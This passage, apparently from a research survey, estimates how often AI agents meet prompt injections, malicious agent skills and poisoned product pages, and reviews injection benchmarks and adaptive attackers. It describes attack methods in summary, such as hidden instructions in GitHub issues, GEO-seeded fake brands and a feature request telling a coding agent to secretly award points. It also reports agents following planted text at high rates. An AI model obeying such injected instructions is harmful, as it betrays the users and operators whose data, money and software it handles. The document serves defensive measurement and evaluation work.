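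A single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, was responsible for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Of the other 2,522 skills, six were malicious, or 0.24%, so the campaign had raised the marketplace's rate about fiftyfold. By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the rate had fallen below 8% because the marketplace had grown faster.

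Other companies examined the same marketplace within weeks and reported very different figures. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security firm Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analyzed were malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, lists 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. Snyk's scanner found critical problems in 13.4% of the skills, but the researchers had no time to check every alert by hand, so the true share of malicious skills could be well above 1.9%.

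### What moves the rate

Larger studies with stricter standards of proof have found much lower rates. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index GitHub. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 skills as suspicious, then ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords. Two researchers reviewed every skill that did something suspicious, such as sending the fake passwords to an outside server, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. The team never ran the other 94,093 skills, so the count excludes any attack that got past the first filter.

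Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, or 0.1%. This is also a lower bound, because they focused on hostile instructions, largely left malicious code aside, and set their alarm threshold high enough to produce no false positives in laboratory tests. The count rises to 211 if it includes offensive tooling, meaning skills that help a user attack someone else. Such a skill counts as hostile content here only if it also attacks its own user.

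That distinction affects the highest recent figure, which comes from *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Between July and August 2026, the researchers scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skillsmp. Language models judged 206 malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4%. Offensive tooling made up about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat, so the share that is hostile to users is probably nearer 3.6%. The paper reports no precision for these verdicts. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% received the same verdict. They checked more thoroughly for missed threats, reading in full 140 randomly chosen listings that had been judged benign and finding none.

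Pandey and colleagues also did not intend their sample to represent either marketplace. They chose listings by popularity and left out both the most popular skills and those that nobody uses. Their choice of listings affected the result. When they expanded the ClawHub part of the sample from 862 listings to 2,362, the share with a threat signal fell from 6.3% to 3.6%.

Bulk uploads also distort the figures. A single actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered from public sources for *MalSkillBench*, and 86.3% of the 703 relied on the same trick, a fake software dependency. An attacker can easily upload another hundred copies, which raises the rate without adding a new kind of attack. A count of distinct campaigns would be steadier, but it would understate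 how often a user browsing the marketplace comes across one of the copies.

Cleanup lowers the figure. Only eight of Snyk's 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available when the report came out, so a scan of the live marketplace that day would have found about a tenth as many as a scan of everything ever published there. The registries also removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. The historical count is the better guide to how often attackers publish malicious skills, but it overstates how many a user can install today, so the live count is better for that purpose.

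Neither count reflects how many people install each skill. Li and colleagues cite a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was stopped. Popular skills are at most somewhat safer. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, the threat rate on ClawHub fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded listings to 2.0% among the most downloaded, but there was no such trend on skillsmp. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download numbers.

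A clean skill can also become hostile later. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names an attacker could have registered. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads.

### Why scanners disagree

Marketplaces display verdicts from automatic scanners, but the scanners disagree too much for their verdicts to serve as a base rate. Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners across ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh, and found that they failed between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

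The main reason is that scanners look for different things. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three of them on the 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026:

- VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus engines, flagged 7.8%.
- A static analyzer, which looks for risky patterns in code and text, flagged 6.6%.
- SkillSpector, which uses a language model to judge what a skill's instructions and permissions would allow, flagged 48.7%.

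All three flagged just 0.69% of the skills. ClawHub's own automated review, which weighs these signals along with the skill's origin and other context, labeled 206 skills malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (37.8%). "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious skills, while SkillSpector had flagged only 7% of them but 75% of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues don't use these verdicts to estimate prevalence because no person had checked most of them.

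A skill can be powerful without being hostile. Half of the listings Pandey and colleagues examined could apparently run shell commands, and seven in ten had at least one capability of that sort. A scanner that measures what a skill could do will therefore flag a large share of any marketplace, even if very few authors mean harm.

Scanners also describe and grade the same behavior differently. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-message skill that passes an access token to a script in its command line, where the token could leak. One scanner rated this a serious credential risk and blocked the skill. A second reported only missing warnings and let it pass, and two others reported no credential problem. Gao and colleagues sorted the scanners' reports on 386 marketplace skills into common types of risky behavior. They found that 79.9% of the skill-and-behavior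 pairs appeared in only one scanner's report. The figure was 82.4% for known malicious skills, so the disagreement isn't limited to borderline cases.

Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and had a language model compare each skill with the project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This percentage applies only to skills that had already failed two scans, so it is not the share of all skills that are malicious. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can get around this check by building a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

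### Rates by channel

Many of the tricks in malicious skills come from older software registries. In one skill shown by Guo and colleagues, the code that gives an attacker remote control of the computer is nearly identical to code in a package on PyPI, the main Python registry. Collections of malicious packages from PyPI and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, are useful for studying such tricks, but they can't be used to calculate a base rate unless they include the number of packages checked.

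In the table, even the lowest rate for skills is about 3,000 times the rate of attacks in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. Part of that gap arises because most of the skill audits also count malicious code, while the GitHub census counts only hidden instructions.

| Channel and source | Unit | Numerator | Denominator | Rate per million | Date of content or scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
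| Open web, Khodayari and colleagues | Page | 9,676 with an injection of any kind | 1.2 billion | 8 | October 2025 |
| Open web, same study | Page | At most 1,408 hostile to the user | 1.2 billion | At most 1.2 | October 2025 |
| GitHub, Nakibly and Babo | Issue, pull request or comment | 2,281 with hidden AI-directed text | 142.7 million | 16 | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| GitHub, same study | Issue, pull request or comment | 43 attacks | 142.7 million | 0.3 | August 2025 to September 2026 |
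| Popular GitHub projects, same study | README | 4 attacks | 2 million | 2 | June 2026 |
| New GitHub projects, same study | README | 0 attacks | 250,000 | 0 | October 2026 |
| Two skill registries, Liu and colleagues | Skill | 157 confirmed malicious | 98,380 | 1,600 | January 2026 |
| ClawHub, Koi | Skill | 341 judged malicious | 2,857 | 119,000 | Early 2026 |
| ClawHub, Koi's update | Skill | 824 judged malicious | Over 10,700 | 77,000 | February 2026 |
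| ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skill ever published | 76 confirmed malicious | 3,984 | 19,000 | February 2026 |
| ClawHub, Koc and colleagues | Public skill | 206 with an automated malicious verdict | 67,453 | 3,100 | May 2026 |
| Three marketplaces, Etteib and colleagues | Skill | 131 confirmed malicious | About 134,000 | 980 | Published June 2026 |
| ClawHub and skillsmp, Pandey and colleagues | Listing | 338 judged malicious or suspicious | 6,309 | 54,000 | July to August 2026 |

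## How often does an agent meet hostile content during a task?

The rates in the table above are per item, but an agent may read anywhere from one item to several hundred in a task. Its risk per task depends on how many items it reads and how it comes to read them.

### From items to tasks

Let π be the share of items that are hostile and n the number of items the agent reads. Any one item is clean with probability 1 − π. If the items are independent random draws, all n are clean with probability (1 − π)^n, so the chance of at least one exposure is

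1 − (1 − π)^n

When nπ is much smaller than 1, this is almost exactly nπ.

About one web page in 124,000 contains an injection of some kind, so an agent that reads 30 random pages per task would meet one in about one task in 4,100. It would meet text that is hostile to the user in at most one task in 28,000. Thirty pages is a lot for one task. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents answering shopping questions without special warnings averaged between 5 and 12 searches and page reads per question. At ten pages per task, an agent would meet an injection of any kind in one task in 12,400.

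At one attack per 3.3 million items, an agent that triages 1,000 GitHub issues a day meets an attack about once every nine years on average. It has a 10% chance of meeting one in any given year and a 37% chance of meeting none in the first nine years.

Exposures that are rare for one user can be routine for a large operator. At the rate for injections of any kind, a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day, involving 30 pages each, would see about 240 exposures.

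The shortcut nπ overstates the chance of meeting at least one hostile item when such items are common. If 12% of skills are malicious, as Koi reported for ClawHub in early 2026, a user who installs 20 at random will get 2.4 malicious ones on average, but the chance of getting at least one is 92%.

### Clustering and search ranking

Affected pages cluster on particular hosts, so the pages an agent reads aren't independent draws. The affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl are on only 285 hosts. In their wider dataset, one host has 540 pages that tell AI readers to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other. An agent that works through that site meets the instruction repeatedly, while most other agents never see it.

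For random reading, the formula gives roughly the highest exposure rate possible for a given page rate, and clustering hostile pages on the same sites lowers it. In the extreme case, where hostile pages fill entire sites and every task stays on one site, an agent would meet hostile text in only one task in 124,000, instead of one in 4,100, but it would read 30 hostile pages in that task. The average number of hostile pages per task is the same in both cases.

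However, agents mostly open pages that a search engine ranks highly, not a random sample. Popular domains carry fewer injections, so for many queries the true risk is probably below the average. It can be far above the average when someone profits from the answer, as with product recommendations. Sellers now pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), the publishing of web content designed to make AI systems retrieve and recommend a product. Older search spam usually required operators to run or hijack websites and build links to them. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one GEO network, points out that GEO operators only need their articles to be among the pages an AI system retrieves, so they can publish on platforms the system already trusts.

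For *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), Luo and Chen collected ten search results for each of 225 product queries, mostly in Chinese, in April 2026. In 52.4% of queries, the top result was on a forum, blog platform or similar site where any account holder can post. At least one of the top three results was on such a site in 74%. Luo and Chen did not count how many of the pages were fake, so these figures measure only the opportunity to post fake content.

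They then replaced the real brand on one page with an invented one and asked models for a recommendation. With the altered page in first place, the two most susceptible models recommended the fake brand in 27% of tests. In second to tenth place, the same page worked in only 1% to 4% of tests. This test covered six open-weights models and only digital products, but it suggests that a count of hostile pages can be a poor measure of their influence, because one well-placed page for one query may have more effect than a thousand pages nobody searches for.

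### The Apollo-9 fitness tracker

In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how quickly someone can get false claims into an AI model's answers. For the program, an industry insider invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026), he bought GEO software on a shopping site and entered the false details. The software wrote more than a dozen promotional articles and published two of them through accounts he had prepared. Two hours later, an AI model quoted the articles when he asked about the Apollo-9.

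That question named the product, so a search had little else to find. The later result is more worrying because the question didn't name a product. Over the next three days, the insider published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and user testimonials. He then asked several models to recommend smart health bracelets, and two of them listed the Apollo-9.

Adding the 13 articles to the 1.2 billion pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched would raise the rate by only about 0.01 per million. A phrase search would probably have missed them anyway because, according to City News Service, they contained false claims rather than instructions to an AI. Yet a chatbot was soon recommending the Apollo-9 to users looking for smart wristbands. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported on 19 March that it had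 done so over the past week.

The case doesn't provide an exposure rate, because none of these reports gives the number of queries or the share of answers that included the fake. It was also a staged demonstration, but the business behind it is real. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) lists prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months of GEO service. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a top-three place on any AI platform. That is a sales pitch, and some of those clients may sell good products. Even so, a seller can apparently buy a much higher exposure rate on a chosen query for less than many advertising campaigns cost.

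### Attackers choose their targets

On GitHub, attackers can target a particular agent instead of waiting for one to find the attack by chance. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests, 39 were in issues, which a triage agent typically receives in full as soon as someone opens them.

GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so we can roughly estimate how often attacks appear in a single project. Nakibly and Babo list four attacks on Google's Gemini CLI, from number 21573 on 7 March 2026 to number 28901 on 19 August. That is about one attack in 1,800 items, out of about 7,300. The project gained about 44 items a day, so an agent that read them all would have met an attack every six weeks on average. At the average rate of attacks across GitHub, it would have met one every 200 years.

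This estimate is probably too high as a forecast for other well-known projects. Gemini CLI is in the calculation because attackers had already chosen it, and the period starts and ends with an attack. Counting the three gaps between attacks, rather than the attacks themselves, gives one in 2,400. On the other hand, the census probably missed some attacks.

Small projects can also attract attackers with a private motive, so a list of prominent projects won't identify every likely target. The owner of Kings Herald, a small Discord game bot, uses a coding agent to implement players' feature requests. One player's request included instructions to award the player a million points whenever someone used the new command, and to keep that part secret during review.

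### Should a test mirror ordinary use or assume an attack?

The gap between one attack in six weeks and one in 200 years is central to a dispute about benchmark design. One side wants attacks to be as rare in tests as they are in ordinary use, while the other wants tests to assume a determined attacker.

The case for testing ordinary use is that a benchmark should reflect what users typically encounter. Someone who uses an agent to compare prices mainly wants to know whether it finds good ones. If every test run contains an attack, the score describes a situation that this user may never face. However, an average can hide large differences between users. A rate of one task in 4,100 could mean that every user meets hostile content once in 4,100 tasks, or that one user in 4,100 meets it in every task. The maintainers of Gemini CLI are closer to the second case.

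Another argument for ordinary use is that defenses have daily drawbacks, while attacks are rare. In the replay of real GitHub attacks, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 often returned no answer. Luo and Chen tested two filters that caught at least 90% of the fake brands but also discarded about two thirds of the legitimate recommendations. In the shopping tests by Bi and colleagues, a prompt that urged caution raised token use by 24.5% on average.

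Those who favor assuming that an attacker is present can reply that good defenses need not make agents much less useful. When Bi and colleagues used the cautious prompt on a web without planted pages, the answers became less useful for five of the ten models but more useful for four. A defense with drawbacks can also be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a defense adds one cent to every task and cuts the attack success rate from 10% to zero. If one task in 28,000 exposes the agent to an attack, the defense prevents one successful attack per 280,000 tasks, which costs $2,800. If the rate is one in 1,800, preventing a successful attack costs $180. Either amount is a high price for preventing a spoiled summary but a low one for preventing the theft of an access token that lets an attacker change a company's software.

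The case for assuming an attacker rests on the claim that attackers respond to weakness. Suppose that writing a hostile issue takes $5 worth of an attacker's time and a stolen token is worth $1,000. The attack is profitable if it works more than once in 200 attempts, so an attacker would make money against an agent with a 10% attack success rate and lose money against one with a 0.1% rate. If attackers reason this way, how often agents meet hostile content depends partly on how well they resist it, and a developer who removes a defense because attacks are rare may make them more common.

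There is some evidence for this view, since some of the GitHub attackers had studied the target project first. But the census doesn't show whether attackers preferred projects with weaker models, and attacks did not increase between June and September 2026, when the number of new issues and pull requests rose by 55%. Attackers may be slow to respond or have easier ways to steal an access token.

If attackers do respond, today's rate is a poor guide to future rates. The strength of attacks could change too. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found are fixed strings, which probably helps to explain why so few worked, and they warn against treating that low success rate as a long-term limit. Defenders of ordinary use can fairly answer that injections already on the web tend to stay there, but new attacks can also appear quickly, as when the Apollo-9 went from nonexistent to recommended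 in a few days.

A worst-case test, which assumes an attack, needs a utility check and a stated limit on what the attacker knows and can do. Without that limit, the test could rank agents by their resistance to methods that few users will ever face.

On balance, the worst-case side has the better argument for agents that read public submissions and have valuable access. An attacker can make sure these agents meet hostile content with little effort, and the loss from one successful attack may be large. For an agent that only summarizes pages and can't send data or spend money, a defense can easily do more harm in everyday use than it prevents. For both kinds of agent, researchers need many runs that include attacks to measure the attack success rate, because a realistic sample would contain almost none. They can state the exposure rate separately, as an assumption about where the agent will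 work.

### Naming the scenario

No single exposure rate suits every agent, so a defensible benchmark should name several scenarios and give each a range and a date. The table shows the scenarios and ranges that current evidence would support.

| Scenario | What counts as one task | Chance of exposure per task | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random browsing | Reading 30 web pages | 1 in 265,000 to 1 in 280 | October 2025 |
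| Search on a contested product | Answering one request for a recommendation | 1 in 100 to 3 in 4 (largely assumed) | March to April 2026 |
| Public issue triage | Reading one new issue | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 1,800 | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| Targeted organization | Reading one new issue while an attack is under way | 1 in 30 to every issue | April to August 2026 |

The low figure for random browsing counts only data theft and destructive commands. The high figure counts all text hostile to the user and assumes that the phrase search caught only one case in a hundred. The range is wide because the estimate depends on which harms are counted and how many attacks the search missed. Both affect it more than sampling error does.

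The range for contested products is mostly judgment. The upper end is the share of product queries with a page in the top three results that anyone could have written, and it assumes every such page is hostile. The lower end is a guess, since nobody has measured how often these pages are fake. Having people check the results of a sample of real shopping queries would improve this estimate more than another scan of the whole web.

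The range for issue triage runs from the GitHub average to the estimate for Gemini CLI. A developer should start with an estimate near the low end for a little-known project and near the high end for a famous one.

The evidence for targeted organizations comes from short bursts of hostile issues. OpenAI's Codex project received two within 60 consecutive issue numbers on 3 and 4 April 2026, and Microsoft's Azure software kit for JavaScript received three in a row on 20 August. These periods are not typical, but the scenario assumes that someone has already picked a target. An attacker who fails can post again, so a test should allow several attempts.

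The dates matter because some of these rates can change quickly. A search scenario based on March data may be wrong for a product whose competitors hired a GEO provider in April. Random browsing scenarios probably need less frequent updates.

Payload strength needs a separate setting, because a common attack may be crude and a rare one may be excellent. If a benchmark makes attacks both rarer and weaker, its users can't tell which change improved the score. Bi and colleagues show how to vary strength alone. They added 770 poisoned pages to a collection of 72,039 clean ones and wrote three versions of the poisoned set, with the same fake brands and false claims in each:

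- The weakest version simply asserts the claim, typically in a personal or community post.
- The middle version places it in a plausible guide, ranking or review.
- The strongest version supports it with ratings, certifications and reports spread over several kinds of page.

Claude Opus 4.8, without the cautious prompt, endorsed the fake brand in 29.7%, 38.6% and 51.6% of exposed tasks as the versions grew stronger. Kimi K3's figures were 37.5%, 32.3% and 35.9%, so a version that worked better against one model didn't always work better against the other. Adding more signs of authority didn't always help the attack either, since pages in early drafts that repeated words like "official" and "certified" made the agents more suspicious.

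These percentages can be combined with any exposure rate because Bi and colleagues recorded whether each agent had seen the fake brand. Their exposure rate is artificial, since they planted the pages and 64 of the 120 questions involved a fake brand. For issue triage, a similar set of payloads could range from the hidden comments in the GitHub census to comments from a skilled attacker who has read the project's configuration and can retry after each failure.

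Designers of such tests should record exposures even when they intend to attack every run. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents in a simulated web against attackers that learned from experience. The three versions of the attacker requested an injection in only 66.5% to 81.0% of the runs that were meant to be attacked. The final agent scored 23.85 points lower across all of these runs than it did without an attacker, and 31.88 points lower in the runs where the attacker had requested an injection.

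## What mix of clean and hostile content do current benchmarks use?

Most current benchmarks plant an attack in every run that counts toward the security score. Some add clean runs to check that the agent can do its job. The share of attacked runs therefore depends on how many clean tasks the designers included, not on how often users encounter attacks. HAE-GEO, a 2026 benchmark, places a small proportion of hostile pages among clean ones. Agents still encountered hostile content in about half of the runs on the poisoned web, because they saw the pages that a search engine returned.

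### The early suites and what models score now

InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, set the pattern for later benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, built from 17 tools that a user might need and 62 that an attacker might trigger. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four mock settings (an office suite, Slack, banking and travel). Combining these tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 security cases. If each user task also runs once without an attack, 87% of all runs contain an attack.

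WASP (2025) tests agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab. It has 84 attack cases and 37 clean tasks, according to *Heads of Security* (2026), so attacks make up 69% of the total. *AgentDrift* (2026) reports that in the original tests, attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 16%. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence", since many attacks failed only because the agents couldn't carry them out.

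InjecAgent and AgentDojo give every case equal weight (*RAISED*, 2026), so the number of cases in each setting determines how much that setting counts toward the score. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) counts 949 combinations of user task and attack in the version of AgentDojo it examines. The office suite supplies 560 of these, or 59% of the score, and Slack supplies 11%, though nothing suggests that real attacks are distributed this way.

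AgentDojo's original attacks mostly fail against current models. *AgentDrift* cites a success rate of 13.2% against an undefended agent of GPT-4o's generation. Chang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, on 40 cases from the office suite. No attack succeeded, and the model completed every user task. They then had a second model rewrite the 40 cases so that each attack stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an answer or action without adding a new one. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded, or 17.5%. Every run in both sets contained an attack, so changing the type of attack was enough to produce this difference. Scores for current frontier models on InjecAgent and WASP are hard to find.

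AgentDyn, a 2026 successor, has open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to attack one member of the GPT-5.6 family, then used it to attack GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust member. The attacker succeeded in 2.9% of cases with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. On the GitHub tasks, the rates were 7.9% and 16.7%.

AgentDyn also identifies a weakness in older suites. If a test contains no outside instructions worth following, a defense that makes the agent ignore all of them gets a perfect security score with no penalty. In practice, most third-party instructions are harmless and helpful, such as the steps in an installation guide. A fair test therefore needs harmless content that resembles attacks, but few suites include any.

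### One attack in every session

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) tests personal assistants such as OpenClaw in 120 scenarios. Each is a work session of up to 64 turns in a mock office containing code, emails, chat logs and meeting notes. For the first 45 turns, the agent answers general questions and reads ordinary files. In the next three, it encounters an attack through exactly one channel (a skill file, an email or a web page). The user then asks for documents such as release summaries and email drafts, which give the agent chances to pass on the attacker's values or leak data.

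Within a session, the hostile text is a small part of what the agent reads, as it would be in a real office. But every session contains an attack. The 2,520 reported runs equal 120 scenarios times three trials times seven combinations of model and agent software, which leaves no clean runs.

Attack success rates ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1, both since replaced by newer models. These overall rates weight skills, emails and web pages equally, because each channel has 40 scenarios. Against Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 55% of the time in skills, 45% in emails and 20% on web pages. Real exposure is unlikely to divide evenly across the three channels. Hostile content is thousands of times more common among skills than among web pages, but agents read far more pages than they install skills. For someone who uses Sonnet 4.6 only to browse, the 20% rate is more relevant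 than the overall 40%.

The three rates also depend on the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. In the Nanobot harness, Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to emails (62.5%) than to skills (50%). The form of the attack also mattered. In a comparison of three similar web pages, Sonnet 4.6 checked other sources when a page gave it orders but accepted false information presented as fact.

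*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a shopping benchmark with 264 cases. In 156, the attacker controls only what a real reviewer or seller could write, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The other 108 put the attack in the user's own request, as a reference condition. The design pairs each planted attack with the same task in an unmodified shop, but the researchers ran the clean version for only some cases. All 3,168 runs in the main results contain an attack.

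A language model judged whether the attack in each run succeeded and whether the agent behaved erratically, for example by repeating the same steps. For planted attacks, it also judged whether they disrupted the user's task. Across four combinations of model and browsing software, the planted attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs and disrupted the task in 19% to 45%. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in only about 19% of runs, which means many victims would have noticed nothing.

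Attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled the user's request. When the attacker's product belonged to the category the user was shopping for, attacks succeeded in 71% of runs with one browsing agent and 79% with the other. When it came from a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. A suite's average therefore depends heavily on what share of its attacks fit the task, another ratio designers choose freely.

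### When a failed attack proves nothing

Another StakeBench experiment shows why failed attacks are hard to interpret. One group of attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started at the shop's homepage, and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. StakeBench attributes the difference to runs in which the agent got lost on the way. A more capable agent would get lost less often, so it could appear more vulnerable even if it were no more likely to follow the planted text after reaching it.

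*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with WebTrap Farm, a different project from the *WebTrap* study mentioned earlier. It has 505 attack tasks, of which 160 are harmful requests from the user, 158 are injections on web pages and 187 are deceptive page designs, such as misleading pop-ups and preselected options. Each task has a harmless twin that requires the same interaction. For example, if an attack tries to get the agent to download a file, the twin removes the trap and asks the agent to download the file. A failed attack counts as resisted only if the agent can complete the twin. Otherwise, the benchmark excludes the case from the calculation.

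This rule matters most for weak agents. Agent-E, an open-source harness, showed that it could do the required interaction in 61% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 20% of those. Dividing by all tasks would have given about 12%. For Skyvern 2.0, which could do the interaction in 85% of tasks, the attack success rate is 42% under the rule and about 36% without it. Skyvern's rate is therefore about twice Agent-E's under the rule, compared with nearly three times without it.

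The rule probably makes the calculated attack success rate somewhat too high for unreliable agents, because it excludes some failed attacks but no successful ones. An agent that clicks at random will sometimes do what the attacker wants by accident. All of these accidents are counted as successful attacks, while many of the failed attacks on the same agent are excluded.

WebTrap Farm also includes pages that have the risky element but no attack text. One has a credit-card field in the middle of a course-selection form, and agents often filled it in. On the injection tasks, agents using the SeeAct harness took the unsafe action in 50.0% of cases without attack text and 49.4% with it. With the text-only version of the Browser Use harness, deceptive pages succeeded in 41.3% of cases without deceptive wording and 36.3% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that attack wording sometimes alerts the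 model, while an ordinary-looking form does not.

These pages are a control for how much of an "attack success rate" the attack text causes. For SeeAct, the text apparently caused almost none of it. Multiplying SeeAct's rate by the frequency of real injections would badly understate the harm, since an unusual form on a legitimate site could trigger the same mistake.

### Attackers that learn from failure

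A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as models improve, so some suites include an attacker that adapts. *ANGLER* describes one such attacker, also called ANGLER, and its benchmark, REEF. REEF has nine simulated websites and 8,316 cases, each combining a user task with a malicious goal and a way of delivering it. Programs check the state of the website at the end of each run.

ANGLER first tries each workable pairing of task type and attack type. After every run, it gets a report on how far the attack got, including whether the agent clicked the planted element and whether it reached the attacker's goal but later undid it. A small language model then revises earlier attacks, often starting from near misses. A statistical selector usually picks the revision that seems most likely to work, but occasionally tries an uncertain one. The comparison attacker uses the same building blocks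 but picks at random. Each attacker got 100 runs per website against each of eight models, or 7,200 runs in all.

ANGLER succeeded in 20.36% of runs and the random attacker in 15.24%. The agents completed 61.9% of user tasks with no attack present, 46.4% against the random attacker and 44.4% against ANGLER. Adaptation thus raised the attack success rate by about a third but lowered task completion by only two more percentage points.

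The gain is less certain for individual models. The researchers ran ANGLER's full evaluation of one model, Qwen3-VL, three times and got success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The main results use the first figure, but the average is 12.6%, only one point above the random attacker's 11.6%. The overall gain is unlikely to be an accident, since ANGLER's average was higher than the random attacker's for all eight models, but measuring its exact size would take more repetitions.

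REEF's averages also include attacks that add text to the user's own request, which are not indirect prompt injections. Such attacks succeeded about a third of the time against the two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those models clicked on planted web content at most 5.4% of the time for any type of web attack. Their overall rates under ANGLER, 9.7% and 15.2%, are therefore probably due more to altered requests than to hostile pages.

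*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaPI, a tool for keeping benchmarks current by adding attacks to existing capability benchmarks. MetaPI first records an agent doing a task without interference, including everything the agent reads. It then looks for a text field that an outsider could have written, such as the note on a payment, and generates a malicious goal to match. An attacking model rewrites the payload for up to 12 rounds, and MetaPI puts the final version into the original environment for a full run.

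What MetaPI counts as an attack depends partly on whether the outsider who wrote the content has a legitimate role in the task. Outsiders with such a role are allowed to influence the result. For example, a job applicant may describe their own skills, even falsely, and MetaPI classifies this as ordinary data manipulation. But if the applicant writes that the personnel department has already approved the hire, that counts as an attack because they are claiming an authority they lack. For outsiders with no role in the task, any malicious goal counts.

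The tool produced 183 usable attacks on 107 of 150 tasks from three benchmarks. Against an undefended agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases on AppWorld (personal apps), 45.9% on VitaBench (customer service) and 44.4% on Terminal-Bench (command-line work). An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the harmful tool call, even if the call then failed. None of the eight defenses tested combined strong security with strong utility. CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted data, stopped every attack on AppWorld but cut clean utility from 82.5% to 33.7%.

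Adaptive scores also depend on which model writes the attacks. On AppWorld, payloads by DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at least half the time, but those by a GPT model succeeded only 29% of the time because it often refused to write them. An agent could therefore appear more secure on a benchmark simply because the attacking model refused more often.

Evaluators could also use MetaPI to study rare attacks. Every task works with or without its payload and already has a score for ordinary performance, so they could mix clean and attacked runs in any proportion. The published evaluation keeps these runs separate, measuring clean utility on one set and attack success on the other.

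### HAE-GEO: a few poisoned pages among many

HAE-GEO, the shopping benchmark by Bi and colleagues, comes closest to how an agent encounters hostile content on the web. It has 72,039 clean pages and 770 poisoned ones. The clean pages come from the real web and include advertising, repetition and unreliable sources. The poisoned pages contain false evidence but no instructions, and they promote 154 invented brands, with five pages each, in eight categories that range from sunscreen and power banks to travel agencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about half of the poisoned pages from scratch and made the rest by altering real pages.

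Much as with an ordinary search engine, a search returns the titles, addresses and dates of ten pages, and the agent must open a page to read it. It has ten rounds of searching and reading before it must answer. Ten agents answered the same 120 questions on a clean web and on three poisoned ones, which differ in how persuasively their pages present the same false claims. Each agent did this once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that urges caution, for a total of 9,600 runs.

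Programs then record whether each run involved exposure, meaning that a search result or page from the poisoned set showed the agent a relevant fake brand. They also record whether the agent provisionally accepted the brand, whether it found independent evidence about it, whether it then changed its mind, and whether its final answer endorsed the brand. Even a weak recommendation, such as "worth considering", counts as an endorsement. The main result is the share of exposed runs that end in an endorsement, which is an attack success rate in the strict sense.

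| Agent | Standard prompt: weakest, middle, strongest pages | Cautious prompt: weakest, middle, strongest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7%, 38.6%, 51.6% | 17.2%, 19.6%, 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3%, 47.6%, 46.8% | 33.3%, 49.2%, 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5%, 32.3%, 35.9% | 10.9%, 24.2%, 18.8% |
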